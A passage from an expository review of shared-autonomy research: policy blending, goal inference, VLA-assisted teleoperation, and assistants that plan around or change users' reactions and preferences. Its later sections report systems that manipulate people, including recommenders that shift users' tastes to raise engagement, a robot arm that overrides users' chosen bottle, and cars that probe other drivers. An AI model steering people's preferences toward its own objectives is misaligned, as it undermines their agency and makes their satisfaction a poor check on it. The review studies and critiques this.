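The average task took about 28 seconds. Wrong predictions added 30 seconds, and tasks took 19 seconds longer on average with aggressive help than with timid help. But the robot was wrong in half the tasks, more often than a usable product would be. When the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach, every user was faster with aggressive help. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This estimate is rough because it comes from eight people and one task, but a robot that misreads a shaky hand on 27% of attempts is well above it.

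Users mostly preferred whichever rule was faster, but the exceptions are more informative about agency. On easy tasks with correct predictions, some preferred timid help even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others let the aggressive robot lead and didn't realise they had lost control, because its movement matched what they had in mind. They would have found out only if it had guessed wrong. In a review of the field, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) similarly write that accurate inference makes assistance feel like an extension of the user's will.

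A common objection to blending is that the average of two good actions can be a bad one. Suppose there is a vase between the robot's hand and the cup. The user steers right to avoid it, and the assistant plans to pass on the left. Either route works, but an even blend of the two steers the hand straight into the vase. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can always find some input that moves the robot, unless the assistant is set up to cancel whatever the user does, but their proof doesn't cover collisions.

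### Help that suits more than one goal

Most methods of this kind are *predict-then-act*, meaning that the assistant gives little or no help until it is confident of a single goal. This works with two cups at opposite ends of a table, but on a crowded shelf the user may have almost reached the object before the assistant can confidently tell which one they want. In a later feeding study by Javdani's group, where the possible goals were pieces of food, a predict-then-act method helped only 31% of the time.

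Javdani and colleagues start from the observation that some actions help whatever the goal is. They treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process in which the robot's position is known and only the user's goal is hidden. Finding the best action for every possible belief would take far too much computation, so they use an approximation called *hindsight optimisation*. It assumes that the goal will become known at the next step. The assistant can then work out the cost of each action separately for each goal and average the results:

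$$Q(b, a, u) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, a, u)$$

$Q_g$ is the *cost-to-go*, the total future cost of taking action $a$ at position $x$ and then acting as well as possible for goal $g$. The robot takes the action with the lowest average cost-to-go over the possible goals.

In the two-cup example, suppose heading straight for a cup has a cost-to-go of 0 if it is the right cup and 4 if it is the wrong one. Moving forward between the cups has a cost-to-go of 1 whichever cup is right, because the robot gets closer to both but will have to turn later. With $\beta = 1$, hindsight optimisation and a predict-then-act rule with a threshold of 0.9 behave as follows.

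| Pushes towards A | Belief in A | Average cost of heading to A | Average cost of moving forward | Hindsight optimisation | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1 | forward | no help |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1 | forward | no help |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1 | towards A | no help |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 1 | towards A | towards A |

Hindsight optimisation helps from the start and turns towards A one push earlier than the threshold rule. Its switching point, a belief of 0.75, follows from the costs, so nobody has to choose a threshold by hand. If the cost of knocking into the wrong cup were doubled, the switching point would rise to 0.875.

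Because the method assumes the goal is about to become clear, it never acts just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues think this suits shared control because the user is constantly supplying information anyway, and a robot that opposed people to see how they reacted would probably frustrate them.

Javdani and colleagues also correct a flaw in path-based prediction. When the assistant is helping, the robot's own movement makes up part of the path. Suppose the user pushes once towards A, the robot moves the hand further towards A, and the assistant counts that movement as another push. Its belief that the user wants A rises from 0.73 to 0.88 with no new input from the user. The assistant then helps more and counts the resulting movement as yet another push. To prevent this, Javdani and colleagues update the belief only from the user's joystick input.

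In their user study, people steered a robot arm to grasp objects, using hindsight optimisation and a standard predict-then-act method, which blended the user's input with the robot's according to confidence in the predicted goal. People finished significantly faster and gave significantly less input with hindsight optimisation. But their ratings were mixed, and they leaned towards the blending method, citing a trade-off between keeping control and finishing quickly. This surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that users were happier with faster systems even when they gave up some control.

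The table suggests why people might react this way. After one push towards A, the robot goes forward, which is sensible given the information it has, but the user didn't push forward. The robot also moves when the user does nothing, even if they have only paused to think, because standing still rarely has the lowest average cost.

The cost function can remedy this by penalising actions that differ from the user's direct command. After the first push, the cost of going forward is only 0.08 lower than that of heading to A, so any penalty above 0.08 for ignoring the push would make the robot follow the user. The designer therefore decides how much weight to give the user's command by setting the penalty, and minimising only time and effort is equivalent to setting it to zero.

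### Uncertainty as the arbitration signal

A confidence threshold depends only on the probability of the most likely goal. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso et al., 2026) uses the whole belief over goals. It describes a system developed at Amazon that helps a user pick items out of a warehouse tote with a remote robot arm. The system infers the goal from the joystick and from an eye tracker on the screen, since people tend to look at what they are about to pick up. For each item, one bell curve gives the probability of the observed movement and another gives that of the observed gaze. This is a form of the noisily rational model in which the cost is the squared deviation and a narrower curve corresponds to a higher $\beta$.

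The arbitration weight comes from the belief's *entropy*, a measure of how spread out it is:

$$\hat H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b(g_i)\log b(g_i)$$

With $n$ possible goals, $\hat H$ is 1 when all are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A model predictive controller then looks for hand positions $p$ that minimise

$$\hat H\,\lVert p - p_h\rVert^2 + (1-\hat H)\sum_i b(g_i)\,\lVert p - g_i\rVert^2$$

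where $p_h$ is the position the user has commanded and $g_i$ is the position of item $i$. (The controller can also track orientation, but the experiment used position only.) Genua and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight. In that case, as long as no speed limit or obstacle interferes, the minimum is at

$$p = \hat H\, p_h + (1-\hat H)\sum_i b(g_i)\, g_i$$

This is policy blending again, with $\alpha = 1 - \hat H$. The predictive controller also keeps the blend within speed limits and away from obstacles, which plain averaging can't do.

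For the two cups, the assistant's share of control would be 0 before the first push, then 0.16, 0.47 and 0.72. Control shifts gradually, with no sudden jump at a threshold. But under this rule the assistant gives no help at the start, when moving forward would help with either cup.

Entropy can also be low when the assistant still doesn't know which item the user wants. If its belief is split evenly between two of the six items in the tote, $\hat H$ is only 0.39, so the assistant has 61% of the control. It pulls the hand to the midpoint between the two items. That is useful progress if they are side by side, but if they are at opposite ends of the tote, there may be nothing the user wants at the midpoint.

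Twenty participants picked items in a fixed order using this system and two others. One weighted every possible item by its distance from the hand. The other left the user in full control until the hand was close to an item the researchers had specified in advance, then finished the approach by itself.

| Arbitration | Time per item (s) | Path length (m) | Joystick input | Felt control (1–7) | Assistant's average share |
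|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the belief | 4.4 | 0.47 | 19.7 | 5.65 | 0.68 |
| Distance to a known item | 11.2 | 0.84 | 49.8 | 5.80 | 0.23 |
| Distance to all items | 24.7 | 2.37 | 108.1 | 3.10 | – |

The entropy method was much faster than the others. Its share of control was three times that of the method that knew the item in advance, yet how much control people felt did not differ significantly. As with the students who followed the aggressive robot, people seem not to mind how much the machine does as long as it does what they intended.

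The study is less informative about entropy itself. Neither of the other systems used gaze, so the advantage may come mainly from the eye tracker. Genua and colleagues plan to test the system without gaze, but haven't compared entropy with a simpler measure of confidence computed from the same belief. The order was also fixed, so participants always had an assigned item and no reason to change their minds, although responding to such changes is one of the method's claimed advantages.

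### Combining a command with a pretrained policy

Inferring the user's goal from a list works for six items in a tote, but it works badly in a kitchen, where the user might want almost anything. Recent assistive robots therefore build on *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The user states the goal in words, so only the exact movement remains uncertain. Designers can combine the user's joystick commands with the VLA's using the same simple rules as before. *SAPS* (2026) compares three: a complete takeover, an even blend, and a blend weighted by how closely the two commands agree in direction.

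Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, combine them by Bayes' rule instead. They start from the observation that VLAs usually understand the task and approach the right object, but often fail at the moment of contact. Assistron lets the VLA move the arm by itself until a camera-based detector recognises that contact is near and the VLA is about to open or close the gripper. It then hands the grasp or release to the user, signalling this on screen and through vibration in the joystick. The user can also step in at any other time by moving the stick. During these interventions the system looks for a movement $a$ that is probable given the user's command $u$:

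$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\, p(a)$$

The *prior* $p(a)$ is the VLA's distribution over movements. The term $p(u \mid a)$ is a bell curve that represents a user who intends the movement $a$ and gives a command $u$ close to it. That curve is the only explicit model of the user in the controller, and its width serves the same purpose as $\beta$. The narrower the curve, the more closely the robot follows the joystick instead of doing what the VLA would have done.

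This answers the objection about the vase. Suppose the VLA rates passing on the left, at −1, and on the right, at +1, as equally good, and the user nudges the stick to +0.3. If the VLA proposes the left, an even blend gives −0.35, which is closer to the vase than the VLA's plan. If the user's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the nudge is 11 times as likely from someone who wants to pass on the right as from someone who wants to pass on the left. By Bayes' rule, the robot then goes right with a probability of 0.92, and it takes a proper route round the vase even though the user's command was weak.

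Assistron approximates this calculation. The VLA produces a movement by transforming random noise in steps, and at each step Assistron pulls the result towards the user's command. In a test where people put a toy grape into a drawer, this method gave significantly shorter paths than linear blending or the joystick alone.

In the main study, 17 novices had seven minutes to make a table match a picture by opening a drawer, putting two items away and standing two others in cups. With voice instructions only, the VLA completed 14% of the subtasks, compared with 91% for Assistron and 96% for the joystick alone. Assistron took slightly longer than the joystick (325 seconds against 306), but the user was speaking or steering for only 57% of that time.

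Users found Assistron quicker and easier than the joystick, and said they would be more willing to use it again. But they gave it lower scores for trust and on an item labelled "wanted", which Song and colleagues interpret as a loss of direct agency. Javdani and colleagues found the same split between ease and control eleven years earlier, with a much less capable robot.

Users give up some of their freedom to do something unusual. Bayes' rule favours movements to which the VLA already assigns a high probability, so the prior works against a correction that resembles nothing in the VLA's training. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future versions detect such cases and return full control to the user. They also note that all their participants were able-bodied, although the system is meant for people with motor impairments, whose commands may fit a single bell curve less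 well.

### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

In all of these systems, the robot infers the user's goal, but the user can't see the inference and learns of a mistake only when the arm goes the wrong way. Participants in Dragan and Srinivasa's study had already commented that they liked being helped as long as they could see that the robot had understood them.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, let the user sense the inference through the way the robot moves. Their assistant compares the user's recent commands with what a trained policy for each goal would do, and raises a goal's probability exponentially with the similarity. Its confidence $C$ is the gap between the two most likely goals, so with a belief of 0.73 in cup A and 0.27 in cup B, $C$ is 0.46. The assistant blends commands in the usual way and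 also changes the robot's resistance to movement according to the angle $\phi$ between the user's direction and the one it has inferred:

$$d(\phi) = d_1 - d_2\cos\phi$$

At zero confidence, $d_2$ is 0 and the arm feels equally heavy in every direction. As confidence grows, $d_2$ approaches $d_1$, so the arm moves almost freely towards the inferred goal and resists movement in the opposite direction twice as much as before. Above a set level of confidence, the minus sign becomes a plus and $d$ sets a stiffness instead of a resistance. The robot then responds more briskly when the user steers towards the inferred goal, and loses this extra response when they steer away. If the arm grows sluggish, the user can tell that the robot has inferred a different goal, and can push more clearly before it commits.

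Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, grasped items on a desk with no assistance, with ordinary blending, and with blending plus this guidance. Unlike the tote experiment, this one included changes of goal. In some trials participants kept to one item, and in others a sound told them when to switch, either once halfway through or back and forth. Participants grasped items significantly faster with the guidance than with either alternative, and ten of the twelve preferred it.

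Chen and colleagues also measured *disagreement*, the average difference in direction between the user's commands and the robot's. Ordinary blending did not reduce disagreement compared with no assistance, and increased it when participants went back and forth between items. This points to a weakness in goal inference, because an estimate based on past commands lags behind a user who has just changed their mind. With the guidance, disagreement fell significantly.

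Disagreement falls when the robot understands the user sooner, but it falls just as much when the user goes along with the robot, so it is less clear which of them adapted. Participants rated the guidance higher for understanding their intentions, but also reported adjusting their movements to its cues. In this experiment the sound had already determined which item they were after, so adjusting could only help them reach it. But someone still deciding between two cups might take whichever one the arm moves towards more easily.

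## Planning around how the user will react

A robot that infers a user's goal usually treats that goal as settled before the robot moves. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, explicitly assume that the robot's help changes neither the user's goal nor their actions. But a user who wants the right-hand cup and feels the robot arm drifting towards the left one may push harder to the right, or may give up and take the left cup. An assistant that models these reactions can avoid provoking the user to push back, but it can also deliberately get the user to give up their original goal.

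### A plan that contains the other person's reply

The clearest example comes from driving, where the person who reacts is another driver and not the car's own user. Suppose an autonomous car has to move into a lane where someone is driving alongside. A conventional planner forecasts the driver's path and keeps clear of it, as it would with any moving obstacle, so the car drops back and merges behind. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, point out that the driver's path depends on what the car does. Their planner replaces the fixed forecast with a reply:

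$$u_H^*(x_0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H)$$

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0,u_R,u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the current state, $u_R$ and $u_H$ are the inputs of the car and the driver over the planning horizon, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their total rewards. The first line gives the driver's best reply to any plan the car might follow. The second gives the plan with the highest reward for the car, given that reply. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game.

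To simplify the problem, the planner assumes that the driver correctly anticipates the car's next few moves, which is plausible only over a short horizon. It also simplifies by using one reward function for every driver. Sadigh and colleagues obtained this function by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which finds the reward function that best explains recorded driving. The car replans at every step, as in ordinary model predictive control.

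To improve a plan, the computer needs to know how the car's reward changes with the car's inputs:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the car's own movement. The second is what the car gains or loses through the driver's reaction, and a conventional planner leaves it out.

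As a made-up example, let $u$ be how far the car moves into the lane, from 0 to 1, and $v$ how much the driver slows down. The driver dislikes both slowing down and being crowded, and minimises $v^2+(4u-v)^2$. The best reply is $v=2u$. The car is rewarded for entering the lane and penalised for crowding the driver, so it maximises $6u-(4u-v)^2$. If the planner treats the driver's speed as fixed, it sets $v=0$ and the car moves in by 0.19. If it accounts for the driver's reply, it substitutes $v=2u$ and the car moves in by 0.75. The driver's cost rises from 0.28 to 4.5. The car's reward counts the driver's braking only as a benefit, because braking reduces crowding.

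### What drivers did

Sadigh and colleagues tested the planner with ten licensed drivers in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The car's basic reward was for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In some runs they added a reward for a particular action by the other driver, and the planner worked out how to bring it about without anyone programming the manoeuvres. The car merged in front of the driver to slow them down, blocked two of three lanes to make them move left or right, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to cross first.

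Drivers were slower, moved further to the intended side and went first more often than when the car had only its basic reward, and all three differences were significant. Their reactions went in the predicted direction but didn't match the model exactly. This is good evidence that even a crude model of reactions is enough to influence people, at least in a simulator where a collision hurts nobody. The study measured only whether the car produced the intended effect, so we don't know from it whether the drivers minded.

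Some drivers would not brake for a merging car, so a single reward function can't represent every driver. A follow-up paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), describes a car that tests what kind of driver it is facing. The car gets a reward for reducing the entropy of its belief about the driver, so it edges into the driver's lane or brakes in front of them to see how they respond. In an experiment, eight people drove either while watching the road or while playing a game on a phone. The car told the two groups apart more accurately when it probed them than when it only watched. Javdani's group wanted to avoid such probing in an assistive robot because it burdens the person being tested.

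One remedy is to include the other driver's cost in the car's reward. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) penalises the extra cost the car imposes on another driver, and the resulting car leaves more space when it merges. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) also gives weight to the other driver's reward. In the made-up example, counting the driver's cost as heavily as the car's own reward reduces the move from 0.75 to 0.25, and the driver's cost from 4.5 to 0.5. The designer still has to choose the weight, and may have other aims. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), for example, plans how cars can influence drivers so that a road can carry more traffic. This benefits drivers in general but may not be what a particular driver wants.

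### Steering the user of a robot arm

In shared control, the assistant plans around the user's own reaction. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) considers a user who is clearing two bottles off a table with a joystick-controlled arm and heads for the left one. The robot has information that the right one is the better choice, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. It estimates the user's current goal and their *adaptability* $\alpha$, the probability that they will switch to the goal the robot seems to be pursuing. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the arbitration weight.) At $\alpha=0$ the user never switches, and at $\alpha=1$ they switch as soon as they recognise the robot's goal. If the user keeps pushing left while the arm goes right, the estimate of $\alpha$ falls.

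If two people carrying a table pull in opposite directions, it doesn't move, so even a selfish partner has to take the other into account. A user with a joystick can't block the robot this way, because only the robot moves the arm. Nikolaidis and colleagues note that a robot rewarded only for the task would go to the better bottle and ignore the user, so they add a penalty for every step on which the robot appears to pursue a different goal from the user's.

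In the experiment, the better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and each step of open disagreement deducted 0.32. The extra point therefore outweighed three steps of disagreement (0.96) but not four (1.28). If a user has an adaptability of 0.5, disagreement lasts two steps on average, so the robot does better by insisting. At 0.25, it lasts four steps on average, so the robot does better by giving in if the movement is long enough.

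The penalty doesn't always protect a stubborn user. In simulations, some users with an adaptability of zero still ended up at the robot's bottle. They happened to push forwards at the start, and by the time the robot had identified them as stubborn, it was already close to its own goal, so it carried on. With only three steps left, the penalty for overruling someone is smaller than the point the robot gains.

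The experiment had 51 participants. Each chose which bottle the robot should pick up, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better one. Each participant did the task three times with one of three robots. One robot always went to the better bottle, one followed the user's preference, and one used the adaptability model. Participants who worked with either of the last two robots had been told that the robot "has a mind of its own".

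Of the 16 people whose robot used the adaptability model, 12 went to the robot's bottle at least once and 9 did so on the final attempt. Of the 17 whose robot followed their preference, 15 kept to their own choice throughout. Trust in the adaptability robot averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale, significantly higher than trust in the robot that ignored the user. Trust was highest in the robot that followed the user's preference, but not significantly higher than in the adaptability robot. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern of better performance and comparable trust when people carried objects with a robot or met one in a corridor.

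Nikolaidis and colleagues present this as a good balance between performance and trust, but they measured performance by the points for the bottle reached, and they designed the study so that the better bottle was the one the participant had not chosen. The bottles stood symmetrically on the table, and nothing about the task itself made one better. The score therefore measures how often the robot changed people's minds, and it would measure benefit to the user only if the robot knew better. Only 16 people used the adaptability robot and 17 used the one that followed their preference, so the study could also have missed a modest loss of trust. It does show that people can give up their own choice to a robot and still trust it, so trust ratings are a poor guide to whether users are deciding outcomes.

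The effect may wear off. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested existing methods in online and in-person studies and found that they influence people over a handful of interactions but fail as people get used to the robot. The methods assume that a person always reacts to the same behaviour in the same way, but over time people learn to ignore or avoid a manoeuvre that once worked on them. This gives users some protection, though a designer could respond by updating the model.

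### When the assistant can change what the user wants

A model of how people react can also be used to steer them. The optimiser handles influencing a person in the same way as moving an arm, so if a predicted reaction raises the reward, it will choose the action that causes it unless the objective forbids this. The drivers in the merging study at least kept their own aims and would still have preferred to drive on. But when an assistant can influence its users' preferences, their satisfaction is weak evidence that it has served them well.

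*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies this in software that chooses which items to show people online. Such systems earn reward for engagement, such as clicks. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them, so a system that plans far ahead can earn more reward by shifting users towards those preferences.

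In one simulation, users' tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to be shown. Users with certain tastes were, by design, more predictable and therefore more rewarding to serve. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement moved almost everyone towards one of these tastes. One that considered only the next click had a similar but weaker effect.

To limit this, Carroll and colleagues changed the recommender's reward. For every item the user picks, the reward also counts the item's value under the user's starting preferences and under the preferences the user would have developed if shown random items. They call the second set "natural" because showing random items approximates having no recommender. The table shows the total value of the items the user picked under each set of preferences.

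| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, changed reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-term recommender scores best when judged by the preferences it has given its users, but its choices would have been worth nothing to the same users at the start. Changing the reward reduces engagement by 30%. The recommender trained on the changed reward unsurprisingly scores high in the other two columns, since it was trained to maximise the sum of all three. The setting was also designed to reward manipulation, so the results show that the problem can arise but are little evidence of how common it is.

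Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer them from simulated users' past choices, then trained recommenders on this network instead of on the users. The recommender with the changed reward still scored 15.5 in total when judged by the users' true preferences, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary one. A company could in principle use such a model to look for harmful shifts in preferences before exposing anyone to a new recommender, although the same model would also help it cause them.

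The main objection is that the penalty also discourages changes people would welcome. Someone who comes to love jazz through a recommender has moved away from both their starting preferences and their "natural" ones. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution.

### Whose judgement should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem more generally, extending the Markov decision process so that the user's reward function can change over time and the assistant's actions can affect how it changes. Two versions of the same user may then disagree about which policy is best, and the model doesn't determine which of them is right.

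In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, but if he saw them he would become a believer and want more. The first video is worth −100 to him and each later one +100. Suppose showing him nothing is worth 0. Two videos total 0 and three total +100, so an assistant that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans three or more steps ahead.

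Judging everything by Bob's original preferences solves this case but fails in others. If Bob already believes the theories when the assistant learns his preferences, the assistant will keep him believing them even if he later begins to doubt. The paper adapts another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

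Shortening the planning horizon is only a partial remedy. With a horizon of one step, the assistant never shows Bob the first video, but a system with a short horizon also chooses clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and erodes the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon may avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious problem with each.

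| What the assistant judges its actions by | Main objection |
|---|---|
| The user's preferences at each moment | Makes it worthwhile to turn users into people who are easier to please |
| The user's final preferences | Ignores earlier objections, so even a one-step plan can manipulate |
| The user's starting preferences | Locks users in, or pursues an ambition they no longer have |
| The preferences they would have had without the assistant | Gives up on improving them, and can still push users away from them |
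| Preferences at each moment, using only plans that leave their development unchanged | Often permits little or nothing |
| Preferences at the next step only | Makes the assistant less capable and still allows clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences the user could come to have, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

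The last is the researchers' own proposal, which allows influence as long as every possible version of the user would rate the result at least as highly as having no help. Bob's two selves don't agree on any action, so the assistant does nothing. Even doing nothing can be hard to define, since a news feed has to show something.

No formula can fully solve the problem, because whether an influence is acceptable depends on facts other than the rewards. Suppose Bob dreads his first piano lesson and then comes to love playing. The rewards could be exactly the same as for the conspiracy videos, but many people would want the assistant to encourage him.

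### Setting limits on influence

In more recent work, researchers mostly accept that assistants will change people and ask how much change to allow. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) consider the veto rule too conservative for real systems. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. The assistant maximises an estimate of the user's wellbeing within limits on how it may change the user. One limit caps the total conflict between layers, which restricts how much the assistant can feed cravings at the expense of long-held commitments. Another caps how much the user, judging by their final preferences, would regret the whole course of events.

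That second limit has the same weakness as the second row of the table, since an assistant can reduce a user's later regret by changing the user. Kanwal and Tran also want influence to be free of manipulation and grounded in accurate beliefs, which would help if it could be measured. They describe their proposal as a sketch, and someone still has to infer the four layers from behaviour and decide how much conflict or regret is acceptable.

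*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population, and examines how closely assistants should follow current values when society is changing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised assistants but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users towards its own objectives and then appears to be serving their wishes.

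Not all influence is a loss of agency. A driver signals before changing lanes to affect what the driver behind will do. Sadigh's overview for engineers, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes cars that influence others as more efficient and in many settings safer. In one simulation, a car slowed down and made room to find out whether another driver wanted to merge. The other driver merged sooner, although the car had no reward for helping. Tutoring programs and therapy chatbots are useful largely because they change people.

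The signal is easy to accept because it gives the other driver accurate information in time to decide what to do. The robot in the bottle experiment gave its users no reason to prefer the other bottle and just moved towards it. If it could have told them that their bottle was too heavy, many might have switched willingly, and those who didn't would have known what they were choosing.

Users could also say in advance which influences they accept. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people's reward functions cover changes to their own preferences, which their 2024 model can't express directly. But such wishes can change too. In their opening example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Obeying the second instruction would make the first worthless, but refusing would override what she wants now.

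## Learning to assist without a stated model of the user

Before an assistant can infer a user's goal from a list, or plan around the user's reactions, its designers have to write down the possible goals and a rule for how the user behaves. This is hard when, for example, a novice wants to land a drone so that its camera faces a particular chair, because the camera's target could be almost anything and novices make errors that no simple equation describes. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents an assistant that needs neither the list nor the rule. It learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, given the situation and the user's control inputs.

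### The user's input as one more sensor

At each step, a neural network receives the sensor readings $s_t$ with the user's input $h_t$ appended, as though the joystick were another sensor. For every action $a$ the assistant could take, the network estimates $Q(s_t,h_t,a)$, the total future reward to expect from it. A method called *Q-learning* trains the network by moving each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the best estimate for the next step:

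$$Q(s_t,h_t,a_t)\;\leftarrow\; r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},h_{t+1},a')$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The designer writes the part of the reward that applies to every user, such as penalties for speed and tilt. The user supplies the rest by indicating after each attempt whether it succeeded, so nobody has to list the goals in advance. The network can learn what the user's inputs tend to mean without representing a goal, much as a driving policy can learn which pedal presses come before overtaking.

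Reddy and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander, a simple video game also used to study assistants rewarded for keeping the user's options open. The player lands a spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. The assistant's sensors don't show the flags, so its only information about the landing site comes from the player's input. A simulated player who was slow to change actions landed successfully 15% of the time alone, and the assistant alone succeeded 2.6% of the time. Together they succeeded 29% of the time, and crashes fell from 75% to 19%.

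### When to override the user

If the assistant always took the action with the highest estimate, it would often ignore the user. Reddy and colleagues point out that people steer by watching the effects of their actions. Someone who presses left and sees the craft move right can't tell whether they pressed too late or hit the wrong key, so their next input gets worse. Worse input also makes it harder for the assistant to infer where the user wants to go, because it has no other evidence.

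*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) describes a similar problem in a laboratory test of a robot that steers a guidewire through blood vessels. When the clinician rotated the wire and the AI advanced it, the AI could push it forward before the clinician had finished turning it. Clinicians couldn't anticipate the AI's actions and had to adapt to it. Of the AI-driven modes, they gave the best overall ranking to one in which they handed whole sections of the route to the AI.

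Reddy and colleagues' assistant executes the acceptable action closest to the user's input. To decide what is acceptable, it subtracts the lowest estimate from all the others, so that the worst action scores 0. An action with shifted score $Q'(a)$ is acceptable if

$$Q'(a)\ge(1-\alpha)\,Q'(a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action. The tolerance $\alpha$ runs in the opposite direction from the arbitration weight in policy blending. At 0 the assistant takes its own best action, and at 1 it keeps whatever the user chose.

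For example, suppose the player steers left with the main engine off, and the network gives these estimates:

| Action | Estimated reward | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left, engine off (the user's input) | −55 | 25 |
| Steer left, engine on | −30 | 50 |
| No steering, engine off | −80 | 0 |

With $\alpha=0.6$ the cutoff is 20, so the assistant leaves the user's input unchanged. With $\alpha=0.4$ the cutoff rises to 30, and the assistant turns the engine on but still steers left. The assistant's choice changes at $\alpha=0.5$. Without the shift, the cutoff at $\alpha=0.6$ would be −12, and even the best action would fall below it.

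The rule measures every action against the worst one available, so the user's freedom at a fixed $\alpha$ depends on how bad that worst action is. If a fourth action had an estimate of −180, the user's input would score 125 and the best action 150. The cutoff at $\alpha=0.4$ would be 90, so the assistant would accept the input it overrode before.

The best $\alpha$ also depends on the user. It was about 0.5 for simulated players who were slow or sometimes pressed the wrong key, and 0 for one who steered towards the flags but never used the main engine. At 0, the assistant uses the commands only to work out where the user wants to land, and it controls all of the flying.

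### Human players and drone pilots

Twelve people then played 30 rounds with the assistant, at $\alpha = 0.6$, and 30 without it. When they pressed no key, $\alpha$ dropped to 0 and the assistant took over. Unlike Javdani's robot arm, the game had a separate key for deliberately doing nothing, so a player could tell the assistant to let the craft fall.

Every player landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with the assistant's help. Player and assistant together also succeeded more often than the assistant alone, but they crashed more often, as one would expect from a rule that lets some of the user's mistakes through. Players found the help useful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft.

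In a second study, four people tried to land a real quadrotor drone on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects, such as a red chair. The assistant knew where the pad was but not which object the camera had to face. People rarely reached the pad alone but consistently reached it with help. They tended to turn the camera first and then let go of the controls while the assistant flew to the pad. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because of the small sample. The study also doesn't test the threshold rule, since $\alpha$ was 1 whenever the user pressed a key and 0 otherwise, which let the user take control back from the assistant at any moment.

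### An adaptive menu trained on a simulated user

Learning by trial and error takes far more attempts than people will sit through, so Reddy and colleagues first trained the assistant without a user, then fine-tuned it with each person. In *MARLUI*, Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) trained the adaptive toolbar from Langerak's dissertation entirely on a simulated user.

The task is to dress a game character in virtual reality to match a target. The character has five attributes, such as shirt and backpack, with three options each, which makes 243 possible characters. The toolbar shows three items at a time, and a "Next" button brings up more. In the ordinary version, each page holds the three options for one attribute. In the adaptive version, the assistant chooses which items to show.

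The simulated user has two levels. The upper level is a learned policy that picks which slot to click. Its state consists of the cursor position, the items in the slots, the character's current appearance and the target appearance. The lower level, which isn't learned, moves the cursor. It aims at the centre of the slot, with random error set so that it hits 96% of the time, and a formula related to Fitts' law gives the time each movement takes.

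The assistant observes the cursor, the slots, the character's current appearance and a history of recent clicks. It receives neither the target nor the slot the simulated user is aiming for. Both learners get the same reward after each click:

$$R=-w\,\frac{\text{attributes still wrong}}{5}-(1-w)(T_D+T_M)+\mathbb 1_{\text{done}}$$

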